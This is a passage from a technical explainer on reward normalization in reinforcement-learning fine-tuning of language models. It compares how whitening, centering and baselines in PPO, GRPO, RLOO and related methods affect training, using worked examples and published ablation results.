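| PPO's critic | A learned prediction for the same prompt | Subtracts the prediction | No |
| GRPO | Answers to the same prompt | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | The other answers to the same prompt | Yes | No |
| ReMax | One extra answer to the same prompt | Subtracts that answer's reward | No |
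| REINFORCE++ | The whole batch | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | The group for the average, the batch for the spread | Yes | Yes |
| *Magistral* | The group for the average, the minibatch for the spread | Yes | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues | Answers to the same prompt | Yes | No, multiplies by 6 |

Reward whitening with the average put back is the only entry that removes no offset, and in the 2019 code the critic and advantage whitening come after it. So all of these systems soon remove the average reward level. They differ in whether they also remove the average level of each prompt.

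### What happens when developers change the scaling

Several groups have run ablations on these schemes, changing one component and leaving the rest alone. Nearly all of these experiments vary the scaling, and every version compared subtracts an average or a baseline somewhere. The results therefore measure the effect of scaling but not what would happen if nothing removed the offset.

The summarization replication tested the 2019 form of reward whitening, which scales rewards but keeps their average. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with PPO, using four random seeds for each size, and had GPT-3.5 compare the summaries with human-written ones. With reward whitening, the models' summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. But among summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening. GPT-3.5 generally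 preferred longer summaries, so the lower preference rate with whitening may reflect length more than quality.

*Magistral* compared scaling within a minibatch, scaling within a group, and no scaling. The three did not differ significantly in benchmark performance or in how fast the answers grew longer, and Mistral chose minibatch scaling. The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, may be part of the reason for the similar results. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a multiplier that stays the same from step to step mostly cancels. This would explain why minibatch scaling and no scaling gave similar results, but not why group scaling did, since group scaling changes the balance between prompts.

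Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Part I*, an ablation study of common training tricks, that the effect of scaling depends on the data. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 128 prompts and 8 answers to each in every batch, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. One training set had 5,000 easy problems and another had 5,000 problems weighted towards difficult ones.

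On the easy set, the policy soon gave nearly uniform answers and the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly. Training was more stable and effective without dividing by the standard deviation. On the hard set, the standard deviation stayed high and dividing by it made little difference.

This result fits the arithmetic of whitening, which gives rare outcomes large weights. With rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer's weight is −1 when half the answers in the batch are right and −9.9 when 99% are. Without scaling, the weight never falls below −1. So as the policy masters an easy dataset, its mistakes become rarer and get larger weights.

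Very large weights are a bigger risk in large batches than in small groups, because the ceiling derived earlier, $\sqrt{n-1}$, is 32 for a batch of 1,024 but only 2.65 for a group of 8. Hu and colleagues instead attribute this kind of explosion to small groups, where the standard deviation can approach zero. Small groups do have the problem with near-ties described earlier.

Liu and colleagues then compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the whole batch's, subtracting the group average in both cases. The batch divisor gave clearly better accuracy curves. They suggest that it reduces the size of the updates, which is hard to reconcile with the formulas. With a batch divisor, the whitened values have an average square of exactly 1 over the whole batch. With group divisors, this holds in each group with mixed results, but groups where all answers get the same reward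 contribute zero. So a batch divisor gives weights that are at least as large on average. Its advantage more plausibly comes from using the same divisor for every prompt, which doesn't change the balance between them.

Hu and colleagues report several comparisons that favour scaling over the batch:

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat benchmark (Chat-Arena-Hard) | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Trained on 30 competition problems: score on those problems | 95.0 | 71.0 |
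| Same models, new problems, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Same models, new problems, 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles, average over difficulty levels | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five benchmarks | 22.58 | 24.10 |

In the chat test, REINFORCE++ sampled one answer per prompt and GRPO sampled four, so a tie is a good result for REINFORCE++. The gap was largest in the test with 30 training problems, where GRPO memorized the problems and learned almost nothing that carried over to new ones. But few developers train on 30 problems. When the researchers trained on the much larger MATH dataset, the methods differed by between one and about two percentage points, and GRPO was ahead on one of three benchmarks.

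The last row is for REINFORCE++ with baseline. About 70% of its lead comes from one benchmark, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. REINFORCE++ with baseline also uses a different penalty for drifting from the original model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization.

Hu and colleagues also cite two results from other work that favour batch scaling. In ScaleRL, a study that used 16,000 GPU-hours, batch scaling was slightly better than group scaling in compute efficiency and final performance. In DLER, which cuts off long answers during training, accuracy declined with group scaling and stayed stable with batch scaling.

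The experiment by Weng and colleagues is the closest test of scaling when rewards are graded instead of right or wrong. In their example, one group has rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Whitening gives the best answer in each group a weight of +1.22. With centering and the fixed multiplier of 6, the weights are +3 and +0.3, so the update reflects how much better the best answer is.

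The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without scaling. The two runs were similar at the start, but the one without scaling then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on an instruction-following benchmark. They present this side experiment, which used a weaker grader than their main runs, as a diagnostic.

Noise in the grader is another reason not to enlarge small differences. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 saved answers each and scored every group ten times. When only language models did the scoring, the sign of an answer's advantage flipped between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding the programs that check hard constraints cut this to 11.8%. With each flip, the same answer would have been reinforced on one scoring and suppressed on another. Centering makes these flips possible because an answer close to its group's average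 can fall on either side of it. Dividing by a small standard deviation then gives the flipped weights more influence on the model.

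## When does adding a constant still change training?

The proof that whitening removes an offset assumes that every reward in the average contains the offset exactly once. A fixed penalty for bad formatting doesn't contain it, and a long episode with a reward at every step contains it many times. Reward models can also have a different offset for each prompt. Even if the assumption holds, the code may subtract a number that doesn't contain the offset yet, or subtract nothing.

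### Fixed penalties

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the OpenAI system whose code normalizes three times. For the two style tasks, the policy generated 24 tokens, and the code cut the text at the first period between tokens 16 and 24 so that it would usually end with a whole sentence. Outputs with no period in that range got a reward of −1, regardless of the reward model's score.

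Because of the normalization, −1 was one standard deviation below the average score of the original model's outputs. Otherwise, −1 could have meant almost anything. Suppose a batch has three outputs that end properly and one that doesn't. The table shows the whitened rewards if the reward model's scores are near 0, and if the same scores are all 5 lower or 5 higher:

| Scores of the finished outputs | Reward of the unfinished output | Whitened, finished | Whitened, unfinished |
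|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, −0.5 | −1 | +0.45, +1.34, −0.45 | −1.34 |
| −5, −4.5, −5.5 | −1 | −0.57, −0.28, −0.85 | +1.70 |
| 5, 5.5, 4.5 | −1 | +0.57, +0.76, +0.38 | −1.72 |

In the second row the penalty has become a bonus, so training would push the policy towards unfinished sentences with a weight close to 1.73, the largest possible with four outputs. In the third row the penalty still works, but it is so large that the best and worst finished outputs end up only 0.38 apart after whitening, compared with 1.79 in the first row. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward model's scores has the same effect as changing the penalty from −1 to $-1-c$.

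In one version of the experiment, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, each time from a random final layer, so the level of the scores could have shifted each time. Normalizing each new reward model kept the −1 fixed relative to the scores of the original model's outputs, but not relative to the scores of the policy's outputs. The −1 therefore becomes a harsher penalty as the policy improves.

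OpenAI's later summarization system seems to have used the same penalty for summaries without an end-of-text token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, who replicated the system, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is trained only on its score at that token, so its score for an unfinished summary is undefined, and the penalty discourages long summaries. The average score of their reward models varied so much between random seeds that, if they had not shifted the scores, the seed could have determined whether −1 was a penalty or a bonus. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also recommends a penalty for answers that run too long, because a reward model's scores for truncated text are unpredictable.

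Adding a constant to every score changes training when it pushes rewards past a limit. If the code caps rewards at 5, outputs that score 4 and 4.5 keep their difference, but adding 10 to both scores gives both outputs a reward of 5. The penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't cause this problem. Every output gets both a score and a drift penalty, so the constant changes every total by the same amount.

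### Rewards at every step

A language model usually gets one reward per answer, but an agent in a game may get one at every step. Adding a constant $b$ to each reward then adds $bT$ to the total for an episode of $T$ steps, so the amount added varies if episodes differ in length.

Suppose an agent is in a building, five steps from the exit. Each step costs 1 point and leaving earns 10. The agent can also fall down a shaft on the first step, which ends the episode without the 10 points. Otherwise the episode ends after 100 steps. The table shows the total reward for four ways of behaving:

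| Behaviour | As designed (−1 per step) | 2 added to every step | 3 subtracted from every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves on step 5 | **5** | 15 | −10 |
| Waits and leaves on step 100 | −90 | **110** | −390 |
| Never leaves | −100 | 100 | −400 |
| Falls down the shaft on step 1 | −1 | 1 | **−4** |

The best behaviour, in bold, is different in each column. With any offset above 1, every extra step increases the total reward, so the agent does best by staying until the last moment. With any offset below −1.5, each step reduces the total reward so much that the agent does best by falling down the shaft.

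Centering the per-step rewards doesn't solve this, because subtracting an average from every step is itself a per-step offset. Suppose two answers both score 2, one with four tokens and the other with eight. The last token of each gets the score and the other tokens get 0, so the average over all 12 tokens is 0.33. Subtracting it from every token takes 1.33 from the short answer's total and 2.67 from the long one's. The totals are now +0.67 and −0.67, although the original scores were equal. With equal negative scores, the longer answer would have the higher total. This may be why OpenAI's 2019 code adds the average back after scaling the token rewards.

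Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that reward functions learned from human preferences are prone to this problem. In the usual setup, a person compares two stretches of behaviour of equal length, and the learner fits a function whose sum over each stretch predicts the choice. Adding a constant to the function changes both sums equally, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. But in tasks of varying length, the constant can affect whether the agent gets more reward by finishing or by continuing.

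They tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. They assumed that people judge how good each decision was, so the learned function approximates an advantage rather than a reward. They then compared two ways of using this function. The first always takes the action with the highest value, which stays the same when a constant is added to every value. The second uses the values as rewards and maximizes their sum over time.

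They predicted the differences from loops, which are paths that return to their starting point. If the best loop has a positive total reward, an agent that adds up rewards can repeat it forever and has no reason to finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted the better method in 73 of them. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

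Their remedy is to extend the stretches past the end of the episode, with a reward of zero for each extra step. The comparisons then include doing nothing, which fixes the position of zero. In a true advantage function, the highest value in each state is zero. In their tests, the remedy moved the learned function's highest values closer to zero, but not all the way. They warn that the learned function still often has an arbitrary bias for or against finishing the episode. Some researchers avoid the issue by making all episodes the same length.

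Systems like the one behind ChatGPT also avoid this problem, because their training treats each reply as a separate one-step task. Knox and colleagues criticize that choice because a conversation is a sequence of replies, but treating replies separately does stop an arbitrary offset from accumulating. If a developer added up the rewards over a whole conversation and an average reply scored 2, ten replies would total 20 and two replies only 4. Training would then favour long conversations, whether or not they were helpful.

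### A critic that has not learned the offset

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that an offset can change PPO's updates even when each answer gets a single reward. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(y\mid x)=r(y\mid x)+\delta(x)$$

Preference data can't tell the two apart. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models, gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

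$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(y_2\mid x)-r(y_1\mid x)\big)}$$

and $\delta(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Wu and colleagues argue that an ideal algorithm would therefore make identical updates with $r$ and $r'$. Their theorem is that PPO does not, if the critic starts from the same parameters in both cases.

The proof compares the two updates on the same batch. The reward arrives at the last token, so switching from $r$ to $r'$ raises the critic's error at that token by $\delta(x)$ and leaves the earlier errors unchanged. In the advantage of a token $k$ places before the end, that last error has the weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, so

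$$A'=A+(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta(x)$$

Since $\delta(x)$ can be any number, the new advantage can be too, so PPO might reinforce a token when trained on $r$ and suppress it when trained on $r'$.

The updates would be the same if the critic's predictions also rose by $\delta(x)$, so the theorem mainly applies before the critic has learned the offset. If the critic closed a tenth of the remaining gap with each batch, 35% of the offset would remain after ten batches and 12% after twenty. The proof also leaves out advantage whitening, but whitening can't remove the part of the offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

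Wu and colleagues' algorithm, P3O, needs no critic. It samples two answers to each prompt and weights the update by the difference between their rewards, which cancels $\delta(x)$. On questions from users, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57% of the time. On summaries, P3O reached almost the same maximum reward as the best of the other methods while drifting less from the original model. We can't tell from these results how much harm the offset did, because P3O also weights whole answers instead of tokens and limits the size of updates differently.

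RLOO and GRPO avoid the problem too, because the averages they subtract contain $\delta(x)$ from the first batch.

Developers who kept PPO have tried to start the critic at the right level. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT and the open-source project Tülu 3 initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model, whose scores already include the offset. The open-source training framework described in *OpenRLHF* (2024) does the same. It also gives the critic a higher learning rate than the policy and freezes the policy at the start so that the critic can learn first. Copying the reward model is only a partial solution, because the critic must make predictions for unfinished answers, while a reward model is typically trained to score only finished ones.

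The 2019 code normalizes scores to average about 0 when policy training begins, so a critic that initially predicts 0 has the right level on average, though not for each prompt.

### Offsets that differ between prompts

Suppose one reward model scores two poems 5 and 4, and two programs 1 and −1. A second reward model gives the programs the same scores but scores the poems −1 and −2. Both models predict that a person will prefer the better poem 73% of the time and the better program 88% of the time. They therefore fit the preference data equally well, but batch centering gives them very different weights:

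| Output | First reward model | Batch-centered weight | Second reward model | Batch-centered weight | Group-centered weight, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better poem | 5 | +2.75 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Worse poem | 4 | +1.75 | −2 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Better program | 1 | −1.25 | 1 | +1.75 | +1 |
| Worse program | −1 | −3.25 | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |

With the first reward model, subtracting the batch average reinforces both poems and suppresses both programs. With the second, it suppresses both poems and gives only the better program a positive weight. Group centering gives the same weights for both reward models.

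Rewards can differ much more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. In the data that Li and colleagues saved, the standard deviation of rewards was about seven times as large overall as within a group of answers to one prompt. At that ratio, if rewards were whitened over the whole batch, an answer one within-group standard deviation above its group's average would get only 0.14 of extra weight, while the level of its prompt would typically add or subtract about 1. Some of the variation between prompts may be real, since a policy answers some prompts better than others, but comparing answers to the same prompt can't show how much.

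These offsets still cancel in the average update as long as the policy can't influence its prompts. In a conversation, though, its replies can affect what the user asks next. If the developer adds up the rewards for all replies, a reply that leads the user to ask for a poem would earn the poem offset on the next turn, so the policy could raise its total reward by steering people towards poetry.

### No baseline

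A standard textbook experiment shows how a reward offset affects learning when nothing removes it. A learner repeatedly chooses among ten options, and the experiment averages the results over 2,000 random problems. The options' true average rewards come from a normal distribution with a mean of 4 instead of the usual 0, and each reward includes random noise. The learner keeps an adjustable number for each option and uses a softmax to turn these numbers into choice probabilities. After each choice, it changes the numbers in proportion to the reward minus the average of all rewards so far.

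With the running average of rewards as a baseline, adding 4 to every reward has no effect, because the average includes the current reward and so contains the offset from the first choice. Without the baseline, the learner does clearly worse.

Suppose the learner has a learning rate of 0.4 and no baseline, and its first choice gives a reward of 3, which is poor when the average is 4. The probability of choosing that option again rises from 10% to 27%. If the rewards had not been shifted, the reward would have been −1 and the probability would have fallen to 7%.

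Adding a constant can harm training in ways besides adding noise. In *Beyond Variance Reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found that two baselines can lead to different learning even when the updates have the same variance, and that the baseline with the lower variance sometimes does worse.

The toy case with answers A (reward 0.9) and B (reward 0.3) shows how this can happen. Let the code sample one answer per step, with a learning rate of 1. A baseline of 0.6 gives an update with no variance on the first step. Baselines of −0.4 and 1.6 are both 1 away from it and give equal variance. In both cases, the probability of B after one step is equally likely to be 67% or 21%. The difference is in what happens next:

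- **Baseline −0.4.** Both answers have positive weights, so whichever one the model writes becomes more likely. B reaches 67% if the model wrote B. The model will probably write B again, which raises its probability to 76%.
- **Baseline 1.6.** Both answers have negative weights, so whichever one the model writes becomes less likely. B reaches 67% if the model wrote A. The model will probably write B next, which lowers its probability to 46%.

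A baseline that is too low has the same effect as adding a positive constant to the reward and makes the learner repeat whatever it tried first, while one that is too high makes the learner try something else.

### Which changes to a reward are harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function preserve the best behaviour and other things that depend on the reward. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 per step. An episode can end in a terminal state, after which all rewards are zero.

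The most important of these changes is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999:

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state that is zero in terminal states. Along a path, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the total changes only by $-\Phi$ of the starting state. The agent can't affect where it starts, so the best policy stays the same.

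Potential-based shaping explains when a constant per step is safe. Setting $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every non-terminal state adds $c$ to each ordinary step, but adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the step that ends the episode, because the potential after it is zero. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that final addition is 100 points, the discounted value of receiving the constant forever from that step on. If a developer adds the constant to every step but leaves out this larger final reward, finishing becomes less attractive than it was. A task that never ends has no final step, so the constant is harmless there.

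A prompt followed by a single answer is a one-step episode. The shaping term is then $-\Phi(x)$, which can differ between prompts, so it is the same as the $\delta(x)$ of Wu and colleagues.

Skalse and colleagues also use *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. The table lists some of their results:

| Derived from the reward function | Changes that leave it the same |
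|---|---|
| Expected total reward after each action | Redistribution |
| Advantages | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| The set of best policies | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state, including redistribution, potential shaping and multiplying by a positive number |
| Noisy comparisons between whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ in all starting states, and changes to steps that can't be reached |
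| Noisy comparisons between fragments of any length | Only changes to steps that can't happen |

These results cover what a reward function implies but not how training proceeds. Even when adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, it can push training in the wrong direction if the critic is untrained or there is no baseline.

The last two rows show which human judgments would determine the level of a reward. If people compared whole episodes with different starting points, such as a poem with a program, unlimited data would leave only one undetermined constant shared by all prompts, and subtracting the batch average would remove it. Comparing only answers to the same prompt leaves one undetermined constant per prompt. Comparing fragments of different lengths would determine even the shared constant, because an empty fragment has a total reward of zero. The zero-reward steps that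 Knox and colleagues add after the end of an episode serve the same purpose.

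## Does scoring outputs relative to each other change which policy wins?

Whitening can change which behaviour training favours, but only because it divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much a big win or a big loss counts. Subtracting the group average also scores outputs relative to each other, but it never has this effect.

### Centering keeps the ranking

Take one prompt and a policy whose outputs earn an average reward of $\bar r_\pi$. The code samples a group of $G$ outputs, and one of them is $y$, with reward $r(y)$. Each of the other $G-1$ outputs earns $\bar r_\pi$ on average, so the expected weight of $y$ after centering is

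$$\mathbb{E}[w\mid y]=r(y)-\frac{r(y)+(G-1)\,\bar r_\pi}{G}=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\big(r(y)-\bar r_\pi\big)$$

The last bracket is the weight that a perfect critic would give. Centering on the group average multiplies that weight by 1/2 in pairs, 7/8 in groups of eight and 63/64 in groups of 64. In the toy case, where A (reward 0.9) and B (reward 0.3) each have a probability of 50%, B's weight in a pair is −0.3 when the other output is A and 0 when it is another B. The average is −0.15, half the −0.3 that a perfect critic would give.

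Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive this factor, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* shows that it also holds when the same output can get different rewards on different occasions. It is the same harmless (G−1)/G that separates the group average from the average of the other outputs. So if one behaviour averages more raw reward than another, it also has the higher expected weight, whatever mixture of the two the policy currently produces. (The derivation assumes that one output can't affect another's reward.)

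### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theory has an equation with the same structure. Suppose a population contains several types, where $p_i$ is the share of type $i$, $f_i$ is its payoff (roughly, how fast it reproduces) and $\bar f=\sum_j p_jf_j$ is the population's average payoff. The replicator equation is

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

A type spreads while its payoff is above the average and declines while it is below, so adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing. A type with a payoff of 0.6 grows while the average is 0.5, then shrinks once better types have pushed the average past 0.6. The type with the highest payoff still takes over, because the average cancels in the ratio of two types' shares, $p_i/p_j$, which grows in proportion to $e^{(f_i-f_j)t}$.

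If the types are outputs, the shares are their probabilities and the payoffs are their rewards, this describes a policy in training. The average can appear in the equation even if no code subtracts it. Suppose a learner gets a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1 for each action, and moves the probability of that action a fraction $u$ of the way towards 1, shrinking the others to make room. The expected change in the probability of action $i$ is then

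$$p_iu_i(1-p_i)-\sum_{j\ne i}p_ju_j\,p_i=p_i(u_i-\bar u)$$

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin (1997) with the theorem that this kind of learning follows the replicator equation when the steps are very small.

Ordinary policy gradients follow the replicator equation only loosely. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives that, for a softmax policy with one adjustable number (a logit) per output, the logit for output $i$ changes at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The replicator equation requires a rate of $r_i-\bar r$, which the natural gradient provides. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) treats the replicator equation as an idealization of real updates.

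The extra factor makes rare outputs slow to spread. If the better of two outputs has a probability of 1%, the ordinary gradient raises its odds about 50 times more slowly than the replicator equation would. With three outputs, the best one can lose probability at first. Suppose the outputs have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities of 1%, 69% and 30%. The replicator equation makes the first output grow fastest, but under the ordinary gradient the second gains so quickly that the first one's probability initially falls. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) removes the extra factor with a one-line change to the algorithm, which then adapts faster in games such as simplified poker, where the opponents keep changing.

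None of this involves the group average. Slow learning from rare outputs would be just as much of a problem with a perfect critic.

### What scaling rewards

Scaling makes an output's weight depend on what else the policy tends to write. For GRPO, Vojnovic and Yun study the average weight an output gets when the other $G-1$ outputs in its group come from the current policy, and they solve the two extreme cases.

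In groups of two, where scaling keeps only the sign of the difference, an output's expected weight is the probability that it beats a random output from the policy minus the probability that it loses. In very large groups, the average and standard deviation of the sampled rewards settle at the policy's own values, and the expected weight becomes

$$\frac{r(o)-\bar r_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}$$

where $r(o)$ is the average reward of output $o$ and $\sigma_\pi$ is the standard deviation of the rewards the policy earns on this prompt. So pairs measure how often an output wins, and very large groups measure how much it gains, in units of the policy's spread.

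Vojnovic and Yun then work out where training stops. They include the penalty for drifting from the original model (the reference model), which has a strength $\beta$. Training is at rest when the push from the weights and the pull of the penalty balance for every output. Write $a(o)$ for the expected whitened reward of output $o$ when the rest of its group comes from the same policy. The condition for each output the policy still produces is

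$$\pi(o)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{1-a(o)/\beta}$$

An output ends up more likely than in the reference model if it does better than average in its group, and less likely if it does worse. The paper's version also subtracts the policy's average of $a$, but that average is zero because whitened rewards sum to zero. The analysis leaves out GRPO's limit on the probability ratio, which matters little when steps are small.

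The denominator has to be positive, so every surviving output must have an expected whitened reward below $\beta$. Vojnovic and Yun mention that a popular training library sets $\beta$ to 0.04 by default. Suppose there are two possible answers, one always scores higher, and outputs are scored in pairs. The better answer's expected whitened reward is the probability that its partner is the worse answer, so with this default the worse answer's probability must be below 4%.

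The size of the reward gap doesn't appear in that argument. The next table shows the final probability of the better answer if the reference model gives both answers 50% and $\beta=0.04$:

| Weights | Reward gap of 0.01 | Reward gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centered, pairs | 53% | 96% |
| Centered, very large groups | 56% | 98% |
| Centered and scaled, pairs | 98% | 98% |
| Centered and scaled, very large groups | 99.96% | 99.96% |

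With centering alone, a gap of 0.01 is too small to move the policy far from the reference model. With scaling, the policy almost never gives the worse answer, unless the gap is so small that the constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator matters.

Scaling has this effect because the code divides the rewards by $\sigma_\pi$ but does not divide the penalty. In very large groups, this is equivalent to leaving the rewards unscaled and using a penalty of strength $\beta\sigma_\pi$. As the policy moves further toward a single answer, its rewards vary less, so $\sigma_\pi$ falls and the penalty weakens. Going from a 50/50 split between two answers to 99/1 cuts $\sigma_\pi$ to a fifth.

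A reward gap of 0.01 may be only grader noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

### When the worse answer wins

In the cases so far, scaling changed how far training goes but not which answer it favours, but the favoured answer can change too. Suppose answer A always scores 5, while answer B scores 6 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, averaging 3.6. B could be a shortcut that usually works slightly better than A's reliable method but sometimes fails completely.

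When a pair contains one A and one B, B's weight is:

| | Probability | Centered only | Centered and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| B scores 6 | 60% | +0.5 | +1 |
| B scores 0 | 40% | −2.5 | −1 |
| Average | | **−0.7** | **+0.2** |

In a pair with one A and one B, A's weight is always the opposite of B's. Pairs of two As have weights of zero, and in pairs of two Bs the weights cancel on average. With centering alone, A gains share at every mixture and takes over. With scaling, B gains share at every mixture and takes over, and the average reward falls to 3.6. B's failures still count as losses after scaling, but scaling removes the difference in size between a failure, which loses 5 points, and a success, which gains only 1.

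The penalty for diverging from the reference model doesn't prevent this. If the reference model gives B 10% of the time and $\beta=0.04$, B's final probability under the rest condition is 82%.

In very large groups, A wins again. Its expected weight is higher than B's by $1.4/\sigma_\pi$, which is positive whatever the mixture. For the sizes in between, we can average over all the groups the policy might produce and find the mixture at which the expected update is zero (with no drift penalty):

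| Group size | Final share of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 64% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 20% | 4.7 |
| 16 | 9% | 4.9 |
| Very large | 0% | 5.0 |

B never disappears at any finite group size $G$. When B is rare, it usually appears alone in a group of As. Its weight is then $\sqrt{G-1}$, the maximum, if it scores 1 point above them, and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it scores 5 points below. B's average weight in such groups is $+0.2\sqrt{G-1}$, so it spreads until groups with several Bs become common.

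A reversal like this can happen only if the same behaviour can get different rewards and there are at least three possible reward values. If an output always gets the same reward, raising that reward always raises its whitened value, so the output with the highest reward has the highest expected weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, every win or loss is by exactly one point, so the policy that wins more often also has the higher average reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with such rewards, GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, so on a single question the best policy is the same with or without scaling.

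### Overconfident predictions

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* documents a real case. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a pair contains the predictions 70% and 99%. The 99% prediction scores higher whenever the event happens, so with scaling its weight averages +0.4. But its average reward is −1.39, compared with −0.61 for the 70% prediction, because it gets a large penalty when the event doesn't happen.

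In a simulation with 20 categories of questions, GRPO pushed predictions to 99%, the highest available value, wherever the true probability was above one half, and to 1% wherever it was below. Predictions missed the observed frequencies by 24 percentage points on average with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and by 0.2 points without it. PPO and RLOO did about as well as GRPO without the division. When Qwen3-4B was trained, with four answers per prompt, to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, its average error was 29 points with the division and about 4 without.

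Larger groups would not solve this, though they would in the example with A and B. All the predictions in a group face the same outcome, so the standard deviation of the group's rewards depends on whether the event happened. Once the policy favours high predictions, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by that larger standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The bias was clear in the researchers' calculation even with groups of 1,000. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch should remove most of the effect, because that value would be nearly the same for both outcomes.

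### How large the bias is

Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's weights are biased for any finite group. They assume that each reward is a fixed baseline plus a random deviation $\epsilon_i$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the deviations are independent. The ideal weight of an output is its own deviation. The proof has three steps for a group of $N$:

1. Centering gives an average numerator of $(1-1/N)\,\epsilon_i$, the harmless factor from before.
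2. The denominator $D$ (the group's standard deviation) depends on the same output. Given $\epsilon_i$, the average of $D^2$ is
$$\frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2+\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\epsilon_i^2$$
3. The denominator therefore tends to be larger for outputs far from the baseline. No single multiplier can turn the expected weights back into the deviations, so the estimate is biased.

The next table gives the average weight, under the same assumptions, for outputs 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations better than the baseline. An unbiased method would give weights in the ratio 1:2:3.

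| Group size | 1 above | 2 above | 3 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.37 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.66 | 2.02 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

At the usual group sizes of 4 and 8, ordinary outputs get about the right weight, but exceptional ones get too little. An output 3 standard deviations above the baseline gets about half its proper weight in a group of four and two thirds in a group of eight. Exceptionally bad outputs are underweighted in the same way, which is why B's zeros count for too little in small groups. The last row shows why Hu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of 1,024 or more.

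The normal distribution is symmetric, so in this setting the bias compresses the weights without changing their order. The proof shows that the estimate is biased, but the bias can change the winner only when rewards are lopsided, like B's. *SocialRL* (2026), which extends GRPO to conversations with several turns, finds that the finite-group error shrinks in proportion to $1/G$.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias in centering that appears when only groups with both right and wrong answers are considered. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, such groups of eight contain on average 17.6% right answers, so the group average overstates the model's ability and the weights come out too low. This is consistent with the result at the start of this section. The groups left out contribute nothing to the update, so the average update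 over all groups is still exactly $1-1/G$ times the correct one. The paper also notes that the group average is unbiased when every group counts.

### Trade-offs between prompts

With rewards of 0 and 1, scaling can still change the outcome when one set of parameters has to serve many prompts. Davis and Recht show that in very large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Centering alone maximizes the average of $p$. The slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a one-percentage-point improvement counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

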